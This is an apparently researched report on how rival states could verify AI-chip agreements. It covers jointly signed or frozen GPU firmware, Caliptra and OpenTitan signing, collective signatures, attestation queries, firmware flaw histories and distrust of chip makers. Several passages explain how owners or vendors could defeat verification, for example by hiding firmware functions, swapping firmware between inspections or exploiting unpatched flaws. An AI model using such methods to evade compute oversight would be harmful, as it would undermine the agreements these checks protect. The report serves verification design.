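In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how states could share control of the guarantee processor's firmware. The basic version of their scheme has three rules.

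1. A set of named approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each update. The manufacturer puts their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months, which is written into the update and tracked by a clock on the device. If the owner has not installed a newer version by the end, the device locks down.
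3. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can sign an extension that keeps the current version running.

Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it, such as a limit on a type of chip that only one country uses heavily. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI risks decide how strict the rules can be. Each additional approver also slows agreement, though smaller states could share a seat as a bloc.

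The main alternative is a supermajority, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and a few large companies might bargain for a vote. A state can block an update alone only if the rest can't reach *k* without it, so it needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie put the figure at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, for example, a state holding two votes can't stop the other three. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block updates, which would make the system similar to one with named approvers. But a state that fears being blocked more than being outvoted might prefer the supermajority.

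Expiry dates on firmware stop owners from keeping an old version to avoid new rules. Attestation could reveal such owners, but a state might still delay installing an update until its rival had installed it, and for a while it alone could break the new rules. The first versions might expire after only a month, because they would probably contain bugs that needed quick repair.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each offline licence also set a minimum firmware version, which would have a similar effect. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten that delay but mean more work for operators, especially if their chips are cut off from the internet. A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, could deliver licences without letting secrets leak out.

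Expiry also lets any one approver eventually shut down every device by refusing to sign. In the worst case, an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign and keep computing while everyone else's chips lock down.

Extensions are the remedy for this, but it is hard to decide how many signatures they should require. If one is enough, a state could publicly approve a stricter release, secretly extend the old one and keep using it in a hidden data centre, where the chips would have no information that a newer release existed. If two of three approvers must sign, those two can threaten the third with a shutdown.

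Aarne and Petrie suggest backing up the signature threshold with attestation and rollback protection, so that states can show which version their chips run. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They say the details need further research.

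Expired devices could fall back on a permanent "baseline ruleset" that allows small computations and blocks large ones, rather than locking down completely. This would make a veto less destructive. Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early devices. If its code had a flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

Another variation drops expiry and lets owners choose their updates. They would then install only those that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. This would prevent anyone from imposing an abusive rule later, but also from imposing a security repair.

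Some people might even welcome an absolute veto because they believe AI development with worldwide consequences should have every major state's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for AI research, so that hospitals and power companies don't depend on the outcome of negotiations.

### Two rival states and some neutral parties

Suppose the chip vendor is based in state A, and the other state is B. As in the earlier example, release 8 has a flaw that may let an owner falsify attestation reports, and the vendor has written release 9 to fix it. B refuses to sign release 9, perhaps because it suspects a hidden function or wants a concession in an unrelated dispute.

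| Rule | Signers | Who can force a change | Who can block one | The urgent repair while B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | A and B | Only A and B together | Either state | Stuck until B agrees |
| 2-of-3 | A, B and one neutral party | Any two | Any two | A and the neutral party can approve it |
| 3-of-5 | A, B and three neutral parties | Any three | Any three | A needs two of the neutral parties |

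The 2-of-2 rule protects best against unwanted changes but makes repairs hardest. If each release expired after three months, the chips would run the flawed release 8 until it expired and then lock. Extending release 8 would keep the data centres running, but with the flaw unfixed.

Under 2-of-3, A can get the repair approved if it convinces the neutral party, which makes that party an obvious target. If A could bribe or threaten it, or steal its key, A could put any firmware it liked on B's chips, at least if B's owners needed the update to keep their chips running.

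The 3-of-5 rule makes capture harder because a rival has to win over two neutral parties. It also keeps working when any two signers are unavailable. But of the ten possible groups of three, only three include both rivals. The three neutral parties could even approve firmware over the joint objection of A and B, because blocking takes three signers. Two great powers seem unlikely to accept this. They could require that the three signatures include both of theirs, but then either could again block the repair.

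All of these counts assume that the signers are independent. If the three seats in a 2-of-3 rule went to A, B and the vendor, A's government could order the vendor to sign and would in effect have two votes.

### Vendor and owner signatures in Caliptra

Caliptra comes close to 2-of-2 signing in existing hardware designs. It is an open-source security block that companies can build into their own data-centre chips, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1 of its boot ROM, requires both the chip's vendor and its owner to sign the block's firmware. The check goes like this:

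1. The boot ROM hashes a list of the vendor's approved keys and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses. The list can have up to four elliptic-curve keys, plus up to four or 32 keys for a quantum-resistant scheme, depending on which scheme the chip uses.
2. It checks that the vendor keys in use are on the list and that no revocation fuse has disabled them.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with a stored value.
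4. It verifies four signatures on the same header, an elliptic-curve and a quantum-resistant one from each party. If any of them is invalid, the firmware doesn't run.
5. It follows a chain of hashes from the header to the firmware images and compares the version number with the rollback counter.

Requiring firmware to be signed by both the vendor and the chip's owner would give China a veto over firmware for American chips in Chinese data centres. If the same chips were in Texas, the vendor and the owner would both be under American law, so two signatures would protect China no better than one. For chips in the United States, a treaty would have to give the owner's key to China or to a joint body.

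It would also have to protect the stored value in step 3. Without that protection, other firmware on the chip might be able to substitute a different owner. The specification lists this value as a register that the surrounding chip fills in, and Caliptra records whether the value came from fuses.

Caliptra would at least make such a substitution visible. It derives its report-signing key from measurements that include the vendor's key, the owner's key, the firmware's version and the rollback counter. Changing the owner's key would therefore change the report-signing key. The measurements also include the state of a fuse that turns off the rollback check.

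The two signatures cover the security block's firmware, which is only part of what runs on an accelerator. According to the CHIPS Alliance slide presentation *Caliptra* (2025), version 2.0 added support for a controller that runs the chip maker's own firmware, which Caliptra loads. The vendor could still leave other processors outside the arrangement.

A treaty probably could not count on finding Caliptra in any accelerator on the market. After the project launched in 2022, the consultancy SemiAnalysis expected, in *Caliptra*, that Microsoft and Google would demand it in every processor, network and storage chip they bought. Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) introduced the current design in *Caliptra 2.1* in October 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced talks for that October by speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA, including work on version 2.2, but named no accelerator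 that ships with Caliptra. Axiado has built it into a chip that helps control servers, but that chip is not an accelerator.

The project's governance would also be a problem for a treaty, because the four companies that decide major technical questions (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) are all American. They decide by a three-quarters vote, so any three can make a change and any two can block it.

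### Changing owners in OpenTitan

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, splits signing authority by stage of start-up. Open Se Cura, a Google project, has a copy of OpenTitan's documentation in its code. According to that copy, the boot ROM checks the next program, ROM_EXT, against a key belonging to the "silicon creator", the company behind the chip, and ROM_EXT then checks the owner's first program against a key belonging to the current owner. The copy is out of date in giving RSA for the owner's signature. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* now specifies an elliptic-curve signature combined with a quantum-resistant one.

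This is weaker than Caliptra's rule for a treaty's purposes, because the silicon creator alone signs ROM_EXT and can therefore replace the program that checks the owner's signature.

OpenTitan's procedure for changing owners is more useful. A new owner needs a signed endorsement of its keys. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the endorsement can come from the silicon creator, whose key is inside ROM_EXT, or from the previous owner, who sets aside a key for this purpose. The endorser can restrict the new keys to devices with certain fuse settings or to a single device, and OpenTitan warns that a later transfer can't remove the restriction.

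A vendor could use the same procedure to transfer ownership of its chips to a treaty body when an agreement began, and the body could transfer ownership to the chips' operators when the agreement ended. If the treaty body's endorsement key were a threshold key, no single state could transfer ownership alone. The designers would have to leave out the silicon creator's right to endorse new owners, because otherwise the vendor could replace the treaty body with another owner.

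### Collective signing: CoSi and CHAINIAC

Five signatures are easy to attach to a firmware file, but thousands would be unwieldy. Ewa Syta and colleagues solved this in 2016 with CoSi, a protocol that combines the signatures of a large group into one short signature. It passes messages up and down a tree of computers in four steps, so no single machine has to contact all the others.

1. The leader sends out the statement *S*, for example the hash of an update.
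2. Each witness *i* picks a secret random number *v*ᵢ and sends back a public number computed from it. The tree multiplies these into a single value *V*.
3. The leader computes a challenge *c* = *H*(*V*, *S*) and sends it out.
4. Each witness replies with *r*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *c*·*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is its private key. The tree adds the replies together into *r*.

The signature consists of *c*, *r* and a list of absent witnesses. A device can check it using the product of the participants' public keys and reject it if too many witnesses were absent. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds.

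At that speed the signers don't read what they sign, so a CoSi signature mainly shows that many parties have been shown the statement, much like the witnesses' signatures on a public log. CHAINIAC, which Kirill Nikitin and colleagues published in 2017, has the signers check the release before signing it. The software's developers sign first, and a policy file sets how many of them must do so. Independent servers confirm that the signatures satisfy the policy, and some of them rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the developers' file. If these checks pass, the servers sign collectively and add the release to a shared record. Each group of signers also signs the keys of its successors, so a device that has been switched off for years can work out which keys to trust.

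Nikitin and colleagues tried this on packages from Debian, a version of Linux, and the process took about five minutes per package. Those packages had reproducible builds, but accelerator vendors have not made it possible for outsiders to reproduce their firmware. The servers check only that the program matches its source code, so they would sign a program with a hidden function if enough developers had approved the source.

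### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a hierarchy of signatures protects its answers from forgery. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has held the key at the top of that hierarchy since 2010. It keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California.

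About four times a year, staff and volunteers from around the world meet at one of the sites for a ceremony. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, who hold the keys to safe deposit boxes containing the credentials for the signing device. At least three of them must be present to activate the device. Everyone follows a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony live. The device signs the working keys that the American company Verisign will use for the next few months. Under the original arrangement, seven more volunteers held parts of a recovery key, and any five of them could help restore a backup.

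The signing key is stored whole inside the device, and the volunteers hold no shares of it. A threshold number of them is needed only to switch the device on. Both sites are on American soil and an American organisation runs them, so the American government could in principle seize the equipment. Rival states would do better to split the key itself, with each state keeping its share in its own country.

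The ceremonies have coped with trouble reasonably well. In February 2020, ICANN postponed one for a few days while a locksmith drilled into a safe that wouldn't open. Two months later, when the pandemic stopped international travel, several officers sent in their deposit-box keys and watched remotely. That ceremony produced signatures covering nine months instead of the usual three. Treaty parties could likewise prepare for a foreseeable crisis by signing lifetime extensions in advance, but an approver that did so would give up its leverage for that period.

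### Signing unread code

The crypto officers approve a short list of keys, but a government asked to approve GPU firmware would receive a large binary file and the vendor's own description of the changes. Its experts might miss a hidden function or never check for one.

A state that signs firmware without checking it carefully still gets a copy of the file, but a public log would provide the same copy without giving any state a veto. Joint signing is therefore worth the extra delay only if the signers can find problems before the firmware runs.

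Supporters therefore want shared inspection, in which each side's engineers review the source code and rebuild the firmware before signing. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals go through designs together and justify every choice. They cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and argue that such weaknesses are harder to hide when a distrustful partner can ask about the reasons for a design. Open designs such as Caliptra help with this kind of inspection. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra as an outsider and examined, among other things, whether an attacker could make the chip silently drop a measurement.

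A government that found a flaw while inspecting firmware could sign the code anyway and keep the flaw secret for its intelligence service to use. This risk gets little attention in the flexible-guarantee proposals. It remains even if two rivals inspect the same code, because both may prefer not to disclose the flaw.

### Emergency repairs

The usual answer to a harmful veto is an emergency rule. A and B might require both signatures for normal releases but let either of them, together with a neutral party, approve a repair for 14 days. If A used this rule, B would get the source code immediately, and the repair would lapse after the 14 days if B still objected.

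The chip can't check whether an update is a repair, so the same rule would let A and the neutral party install anything for two weeks. If the emergency release raised the rollback counter and then lapsed, the chips would have no permitted firmware left. If it didn't raise the counter, an owner could go back to release 8 and use the flaw to falsify reports. A temporary repair would therefore protect honest operators from outside attackers but do little to protect inspectors from a dishonest owner. Protecting inspectors requires raising the counter, and since nobody can undo that, it ought to need everyone's signature.

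Petrie and Aarne's lower threshold for settings offers a narrower solution. The parties could build switches into the firmware in advance, each turning off one risky function, and let a small number of signers use them. A chip can check that an instruction only turns off a listed function, but it can't check what new code does. The switches would help only with flaws in functions that were listed beforehand and that the chip can do without.

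### Who makes the circuits that count signatures?

Because the manufacturer designs the circuits that count the signatures, it could build a chip that secretly accepts an extra key, and the other signers would never find out from the firmware. It could also certify false device identities unless the treaty put the key that signs those certificates under joint control too.

Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor, and other countries would need to trust only that the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie imagine the added cost rising from perhaps 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. The mechanism that compares the outputs also needs protection, possibly with two nested enclosures,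 one made by each bloc.

Under this arrangement, the guarantee processor would no longer depend on trust in one company's circuits, but the GPU beside it would, since it would still come from a single vendor. Both blocs would also become responsible for keeping the chips running. A harmless difference between the two processors could lock thousands of chips, and both sides would have to sign the fix.

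## The case for freezing the firmware for the life of a treaty

Under joint signing, the parties have to negotiate each update the vendor proposes. They could avoid this by freezing the firmware for the life of the treaty. Each side would inspect the same version, the parties would record its hash, and the treaty would forbid any changes.

Reviewing source code and rebuilding firmware is slow, expert work. If the firmware is frozen, each side has to do it only once, and after that inspectors only need to compare hashes. Any new hash breaches the agreement, so it is a warning whatever the change was for. If updates were allowed and recorded in a public log, somebody would have to find out whether each new hash came from a repair, a new feature or an attack.

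A freeze would also make it harder for the vendor's home government to interfere later. Suppose the government orders the vendor, two years into the agreement, to sign firmware with a hidden function. The chips would accept it, but if the measuring code is sound, their attestation reports would contain a hash different from the frozen version's. This check would work on chips already sold, with no new keys or circuits. A freeze would not help against a function that the vendor hid before the inspection and the inspectors missed.

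In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect hardware inspections to follow a similar pattern. Inspectors would examine a data centre closely at the start, then return when the owner wanted to change equipment, when the other side demanded a visit, or at random times. Frequent full inspections would be infeasible because there are already millions of AI chips.

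### What the parties would have to freeze

The agreement would have to cover more than the firmware files.

| Item | What the parties do at the start | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Signed images | Record the hash of every firmware image on the chip and its board | The report may not cover every image |
| Settings | Record the permitted values | The chip may not measure every setting |
| Reference values | Keep their own copy | The copy is only as good as the original |
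| Certificates | Agree to accept them after they expire, and record each chip's public identity key | A certificate may need revoking after a key leaks |
| Rollback counter | Raise it to the frozen version and read it back | NVIDIA has not disclosed whether the H100 reports it |

The parties might prefer not to rely on the vendor's reference values. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggest that the inspecting and inspected states create their own. The two states would emulate a correct start-up together on a confidential computing system, which would keep the inspected state's code private. Both would first have to trust that system.

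Revocation is harder to settle in advance than expiry. The inspector should stop trusting a chip's reports if NVIDIA revokes the chip's certificate because its key has leaked, but should ignore the revocation if NVIDIA made it on its government's orders. The inspector may not be able to tell which reason applies.

The rollback counter does only half the job. In the earlier example with five releases, a counter at 9 keeps out releases 5 to 8, but the chip would still run a release 10. Only the inspector's comparison of hashes guards against newer versions. A future chip could enforce the freeze itself if its fuses held the hash *h*₀ of the agreed firmware and its boot ROM ran a file *m* only when

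*H*(*m*) = *h*₀.

The vendor's signature would then be useless for introducing a hidden function, and equally useless for introducing a repair.

### Firmware that comes with the driver

On NVIDIA's GPUs, the GSP-FMC and GSP-RM firmware comes with the driver, so freezing it would probably mean freezing the driver too. NVIDIA supports only certain combinations of VBIOS, driver and confidential computing mode. In time, it could stop supporting the frozen combination, and new AI software would need a newer driver. A government might accept these problems during a two-year pause in AI training, but it would probably be much less willing to accept them in a 20-year agreement.

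The parties could also lock in an ordinary fault by accident. By March 2025, NVIDIA had repaired two security flaws in its eight-GPU Hopper boards with firmware 1.6.0. But with that version, a GPU could lose its connection to the server during start-up in Protected PCIe, a mode that protects all the GPUs in a server together. NVIDIA recommends version 1.7.0 for that mode, and by August it required 1.8.0 for confidential mode on the H100 and H200. A treaty that froze the firmware at 1.6.0 in March would have missed both later versions.

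A narrower freeze would cover only the lowest layers of firmware, which start the chip, measure everything else and sign the report. The layers above could change, and code that both sides had inspected would record each change in the report as a new hash. On an H100, this would mean freezing the VBIOS, the FSP and SEC2 firmware and GSP-FMC, while GSP-RM could still change with the driver. NVIDIA would have to ship the same GSP-FMC with every new driver. It would also have to explain how SEC2 gets its firmware, which outsiders still don't know.

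Freezing the lowest layers protects the report, but the vendor can still change how the GPU behaves. GSP-RM controls the running chip, so a new version could remove a limit on how GPUs communicate. If the parties use the reports only to identify firmware, inspectors could review each new GSP-RM release through a public log. If GSP-RM also enforces the treaty's limits, the parties would need to freeze it too or sign each release jointly.

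### Showing that the firmware stays in place

An attestation report describes a chip at one moment, so the owner could run the frozen version for an inspection, restart with another signed version afterwards, and switch back before the next inspection. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cover the time between inspections.

Much hardware has an option to switch off secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option, which would permanently prevent the owner from running unsigned code. The owner could still run a different signed version of the firmware unless the rollback counter blocked it. According to Baker and colleagues, vendors that tried to make secure boot permanent left flaws that attackers could exploit.

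A counter in the hardware could record any firmware swap. In the RAND design, the counter can only go up, and it rises by one for every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If an inspector reads the same value on two visits, the chip ran no such cycles in between. The counter must be large enough that it never wraps around to zero. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would wrap around after about 2.5 seconds and a 64-bit counter after about 340 years.

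To verify a freeze, the counter would have to increase whenever the running firmware's hash differed from the agreed one, because a replacement signed by the vendor would otherwise leave no trace. The counter would also have to keep its value when the power went off. Existing accelerators would probably need new circuits for this.

Randomly timed queries need less new hardware. The inspector's computer sends a nonce at an unpredictable moment, and the chip has to return a signed report before a deadline. The deadline must be shorter than the time the owner would need to restart the chip with the frozen firmware. If the owner runs other firmware for a fraction *f* of the time, the chance that *n* independent queries all miss it is

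(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

An owner who cheats 10% of the time has a 1% chance of going undetected through 44 queries. If the owner cheats 1% of the time, the inspector needs 459 queries for the same odds. The formula also works for a sample of chips. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre run other firmware, 459 queries to randomly chosen chips have a 99% chance of reaching at least one of them.

Harack and colleagues describe a similar method, "liveness pings", in which the hardware answers every few seconds. Both methods fail if the owner has copied a chip's private key, because another device could then answer for it. They also need a live connection, which Baker and colleagues warn may be impossible at a site cut off from outside networks for security. The inspector could instead leave a sealed device inside the site to send the queries and store the answers. Chips sometimes fail or restart for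 innocent reasons, so the treaty would have to tolerate some missing answers, and a cheating owner could exploit that.

Baker and colleagues also suggest using the chip's memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspector could give the chip a password when it starts and ask for it back on the next visit. Electricity meters could provide separate evidence that the chip had stayed on between visits. Either method would raise many false alarms in a data centre that restarts its machines often.

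All these checks work only if the firmware in memory is still the firmware the chip measured. *FAARM* (2025) describes attacks on Mali GPUs, Arm designs found mostly in phones, in which someone overwrites the firmware after the check but before the firmware runs. Its proposed defence locks the firmware once the processor has verified it. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 describes a similar protection.

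### Limiting chips to approved functions

Frozen firmware could also contain the treaty's limits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider firmware that allows a chip to perform only approved functions. It might block training a model across more than 16 GPUs, or allow training only for models that an international authority had approved. Rollback protection would stop the owner from returning to firmware without the limits. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this approach as medium and estimate that it would take two to five years.

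They give the same estimate for a stricter version, in which the authority certifies the actual GPU code for each permitted use, such as running one particular model on one type of server. Forbidding certain operations and allowing the rest looks harder. The obvious operation to forbid is backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a model during training, but it is mathematically similar to other operations. Scher and Thiergart rate this option's feasibility as low and put it two to 15 years away.

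A freeze would weaken such limits over time. Scher and Thiergart think these limits would be especially hard to secure without expiring licences that keep them up to date. They also expect better methods of training a model across separate groups of chips, which could make a 16-GPU limit much less useful. An owner could spend the whole term of the agreement looking for ways around a fixed rule. Scher and Thiergart value rollback protection mainly because it lets the rules change without letting owners return to the old ones, and they doubt that the H100's rollback protection is secure enough.

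### How often firmware has needed repair

Firmware has flaws, and a strict freeze would forbid fixing them. AMD lists nine bulletins on its graphics products from the start of 2025 to early June 2026, six of them from 2025, and at least four of the nine concern firmware. In August 2025, AMD (2025) disclosed that an attacker could tamper with memory reserved for the security processor. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that debugging code was still active in the firmware of a video decoder. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed 21 flaws in the largest of the nine bulletins.

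NVIDIA issued at least three bulletins on firmware in its data-centre products over the same period. It lists one from March 2025 on its eight-GPU Hopper boards. Its *Security Bulletin* (2025), from September, covers the management controllers of its DGX and HGX systems. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026), an entry in a public database, describes a flaw in a microcontroller used with NVIDIA's B300.

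| Date | Company | Contents of the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AMD | Three flaws in the MI300X's management controller |
| March 2025 | NVIDIA | Two flaws in eight-GPU Hopper boards, one of them in the VBIOS |
| August 2025 | AMD | 18 flaws, some affecting the security processor's memory or power-management firmware |
| September 2025 | NVIDIA | Flaws in the management controllers of DGX and HGX systems |
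| February 2026 | AMD | 15 flaws, including one in video-decoder firmware |
| May 2026 | AMD | 21 flaws, including seven in security-processor code on accelerators |
| May 2026 | NVIDIA | One flaw in a microcontroller used with the B300 |

That is roughly one bulletin every ten weeks, but this is only a rough guide to how often firmware would need repairs under a treaty. AMD's larger bulletins also cover drivers and desktop products, and a flaw in a management controller may have no effect on attestation. None of NVIDIA's three bulletins concerns the FSP, the GSP or SEC2. NVIDIA's code for these processors may be unusually sound, or outsiders may have found few flaws because they can't easily examine it.

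New NVIDIA products can need firmware fixes soon after launch. The DGX Spark, a desktop machine with a Blackwell-generation chip, went on sale in October 2025. BeyondMachines reports that NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in it the next month, at least five of them in firmware called SROOT. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another flaw, rated 8.2, in the machine's system firmware, which became public in August 2026.

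AMD's May bulletin is the best evidence because it gives the date of each repair. Thirteen of the 21 flaws it lists affect Instinct accelerators in the MI200 and MI300 families. If a treaty had frozen all the software for one of these, the MI210, on 1 January 2025, the chips would have missed repairs for nine of the flaws, which AMD released between April and September of that year. Five of the nine were in the chip's security processor, and one of those, rated 8.8, could let an attacker read or write protected memory and perhaps run code there.

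Six of the seven security-processor flaws on Instinct chips require local access to the machine, so a company worried about attackers on the internet might put off the repairs. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator of servers with no outside connection asks whether it has to repair a driver flaw that also requires local access. The flaw was the worst of 14 that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The question is sensible for a financial company, but under a treaty the chips' owner is the suspected attacker and already has local access.

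The vendor would often know about a flaw in the frozen firmware before the inspectors did. AMD found six of the seven security-processor flaws itself. It released every repair for flaws on the MI200 and MI300 chips at least seven months before the May bulletin, which is ample time for a vendor, or its home government, to exploit a flaw.

If a vendor froze its firmware for treaty chips but kept patching the same code for other customers, each public patch could also show attackers a flaw in the frozen version. AMD patched one of the security-processor flaws on the MI300X in December 2024, but not on the MI210 until the following September. In the meantime, anyone who compared the MI300X's firmware before and after the patch might have worked out the flaw in the MI210.

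Several chips in AMD's MI300 family already have a flaw that AMD doesn't plan to repair, because it is in a part of the firmware that is permanently locked at the factory. The flaw is minor, with a rating of 1.8, and AMD says it can't expose any GPU data.

### AI and the search for flaws

AI is making flaws easier to find. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. Models have improved a lot since then. The contestants had source code, which a chip's owner usually lacks, but AI also makes binary files easier to study.

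During a long freeze, the owner can keep looking for flaws in the same firmware with tools that improve every year. Inspectors can use the same tools before the freeze begins, and they have the advantage of seeing the source code. But they have to find every serious flaw by a fixed date, while the owner needs only one and has the rest of the agreement to look. If the firmware has ten serious flaws and the inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

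This is a stronger argument against freezing large programs than small ones. If the code started with one such flaw, the same inspectors would leave it in place only 10% of the time.

### Smaller code, proofs and scheduled repairs

Supporters of a freeze can therefore reply that the parties should freeze very little code. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about the software that runs on a server's main processor. Linux has millions of lines of code, and in recent years researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. A program that only measures firmware and signs reports could be even smaller.

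Small programs are also easier to verify with mathematical proofs like those NVIDIA uses for some of its firmware. Researchers completed one in 2009 for seL4, a small operating system kernel. These proofs take a lot of skilled labour, although Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the cost. The inspectors would have to approve the specification as well as the proof. A proof about the code doesn't cover circuit faults, such as those an attacker can cause by disturbing the chip's power supply.

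A less rigid freeze would allow repairs on fixed dates. A repair finished at a random time would wait six months on average with one review a year, and about six weeks with four. In the MI210 example, a yearly review would have delayed the September repair for the 8.8-rated flaw until January 2026. Each review would also have to raise the rollback counter. If an accelerator could raise its counter only 32 times, like NVIDIA's automotive chips, monthly updates would use it up in less than three years, but with yearly updates the counter would outlast the chip.

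Some flaws would be too serious to leave until the next review. An emergency procedure might work as follows.

1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it confidentially to the inspectors of every party.
2. The vendor writes a repair that changes as little as possible and gives the inspectors its source code.
3. The inspectors review the changes, rebuild the firmware and record the new hash.
4. Until the owner has installed the repair, the inspectors give the chip's reports no weight and rely on visits, cameras or power meters.
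5. The owner installs the new version and raises the rollback counter, so that the flawed version can't return.

The procedure would fail if whoever found the flaw chose to exploit it secretly. The parties would also need a voting rule for approving the repair, which would bring back the problem of vetoes, but only occasionally. An unannounced firmware hash would still be a clear warning.

If the flaw is in code that nobody can change, the choices are worse. Baker and colleagues suggest switching to other kinds of verification, taking the chips out of use or, in some cases, revoking keys. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

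### Sealed equipment under the INF Treaty

Rival states have agreed before on equipment that neither could secretly alter. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and gave each other's inspectors access to missile sites. American inspectors used neutron detectors to check that closed canisters held permitted SS-25 missiles rather than banned SS-20s. The two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

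Under the treaty's inspection protocol, the hosts examined such equipment at the point of entry each time inspectors brought it into the country, with the inspectors present. Both sides had to be satisfied that it could do nothing beyond its inspection task, and the hosts impounded anything unrelated to that task until the inspectors left. Equipment stored at the point of entry was kept in tamper-proof containers inside a secure building with a dual-key system, so nobody could reach it unless representatives of both countries were there.

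A treaty on AI chips could use the same joint examination and dual keys. Engineers from both sides would approve the firmware together, and any later repair would need both sides present. The parties should start early. Harack and colleagues note that work on the INF Treaty's equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet plant began years before the signing.

The comparison is weaker once the equipment is in use. A neutron detector does one job, inspectors can test it against a radioactive source of known strength, and it can stay in a locked container between inspections. A GPU runs its owner's programs all day in its owner's building, and one data centre may have tens of thousands of them. Harack and colleagues know of no way to fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably image much simpler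 chips with a single layer and larger features, so the INF procedure would suit a small measuring device beside the GPU better than the GPU itself.

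## The case for treating chip firmware as untrusted

Public logs, joint signing and frozen firmware restrict which programs a chip will run, but not what the manufacturer builds into it. NVIDIA writes the code in its GPUs' boot ROMs, designs the circuits that check signatures, and has the factory burn in each GPU's identity key. Some researchers therefore want treaty inspectors to treat chip firmware as untrusted, whoever signs it, and to gather their evidence from outside the chip.

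1. Every signing rule needs a component to enforce it. Under joint signing, the boot ROM counts the signatures. Under a freeze or a public log, measuring code hashes the firmware so that an inspector can look up the hash.
2. The manufacturer designed that component. It could have added an extra key that the boot ROM accepts, or a trigger that makes the chip report the agreed hash while running something else.
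3. A rival state can't rule this out by questioning the chip, because the suspect component helps to produce the answers.

Suppose the agreed firmware has the hash *h*₀ and the inspector sends the nonce *r*. An uncompromised chip running that firmware returns *r* and *h*₀, signed with its private key. A chip with a hidden function could run different firmware and return the same two values, signed with an equally genuine key. More queries wouldn't help, because the second chip could pass them all. Deriving the report-signing key from the firmware's hash wouldn't help either, because that method relies on the boot ROM to compute the hash correctly.

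*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that users of secure chips have to trust that the manufacturer built the chip to its stated design and that nobody kept a copy of its root secret. The factory is often a separate company that could also alter the circuits. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), most chip design companies rely on offshore factories.

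There appears to be no public evidence that any maker of AI accelerators has hidden such a function. But a state about to limit its own AI programme would probably want a way to check.

### Comparing chips and taking them apart

Baker and colleagues suggest checking the manufacturer's performance figures for a new chip by running the same tests on it and on a chip that inspectors already understand. Inspectors need these figures to work out how much computing a data centre could have done. If each chip could secretly run 10% faster than its specification, 10,000 chips could do the work of 11,000. However, the comparison is only approximate, and a hidden function could stay inactive during the tests.

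A closer examination destroys the chip. Engineers strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits from the images. Chip companies already use this method, called delayering, to investigate failures and patent disputes. But modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features only nanometres across, so the work might take too long to catch a violation in time. To speed it up, Baker and colleagues propose scanning different layers of different copies at once, scanning several chips in parallel, and using many electron beams on each layer. All of these need more equipment and destroy more chips. Inspectors could also save time by scanning only certain parts, such as a security processor.

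Good images show whether a chip matches a design, but inspectors who distrust the designer also have to search the design for hidden functions. They would then need to confirm that the design produces the layout they photographed. They could rerun the software that converts the design into a layout, but that can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and repeated runs may give different layouts.

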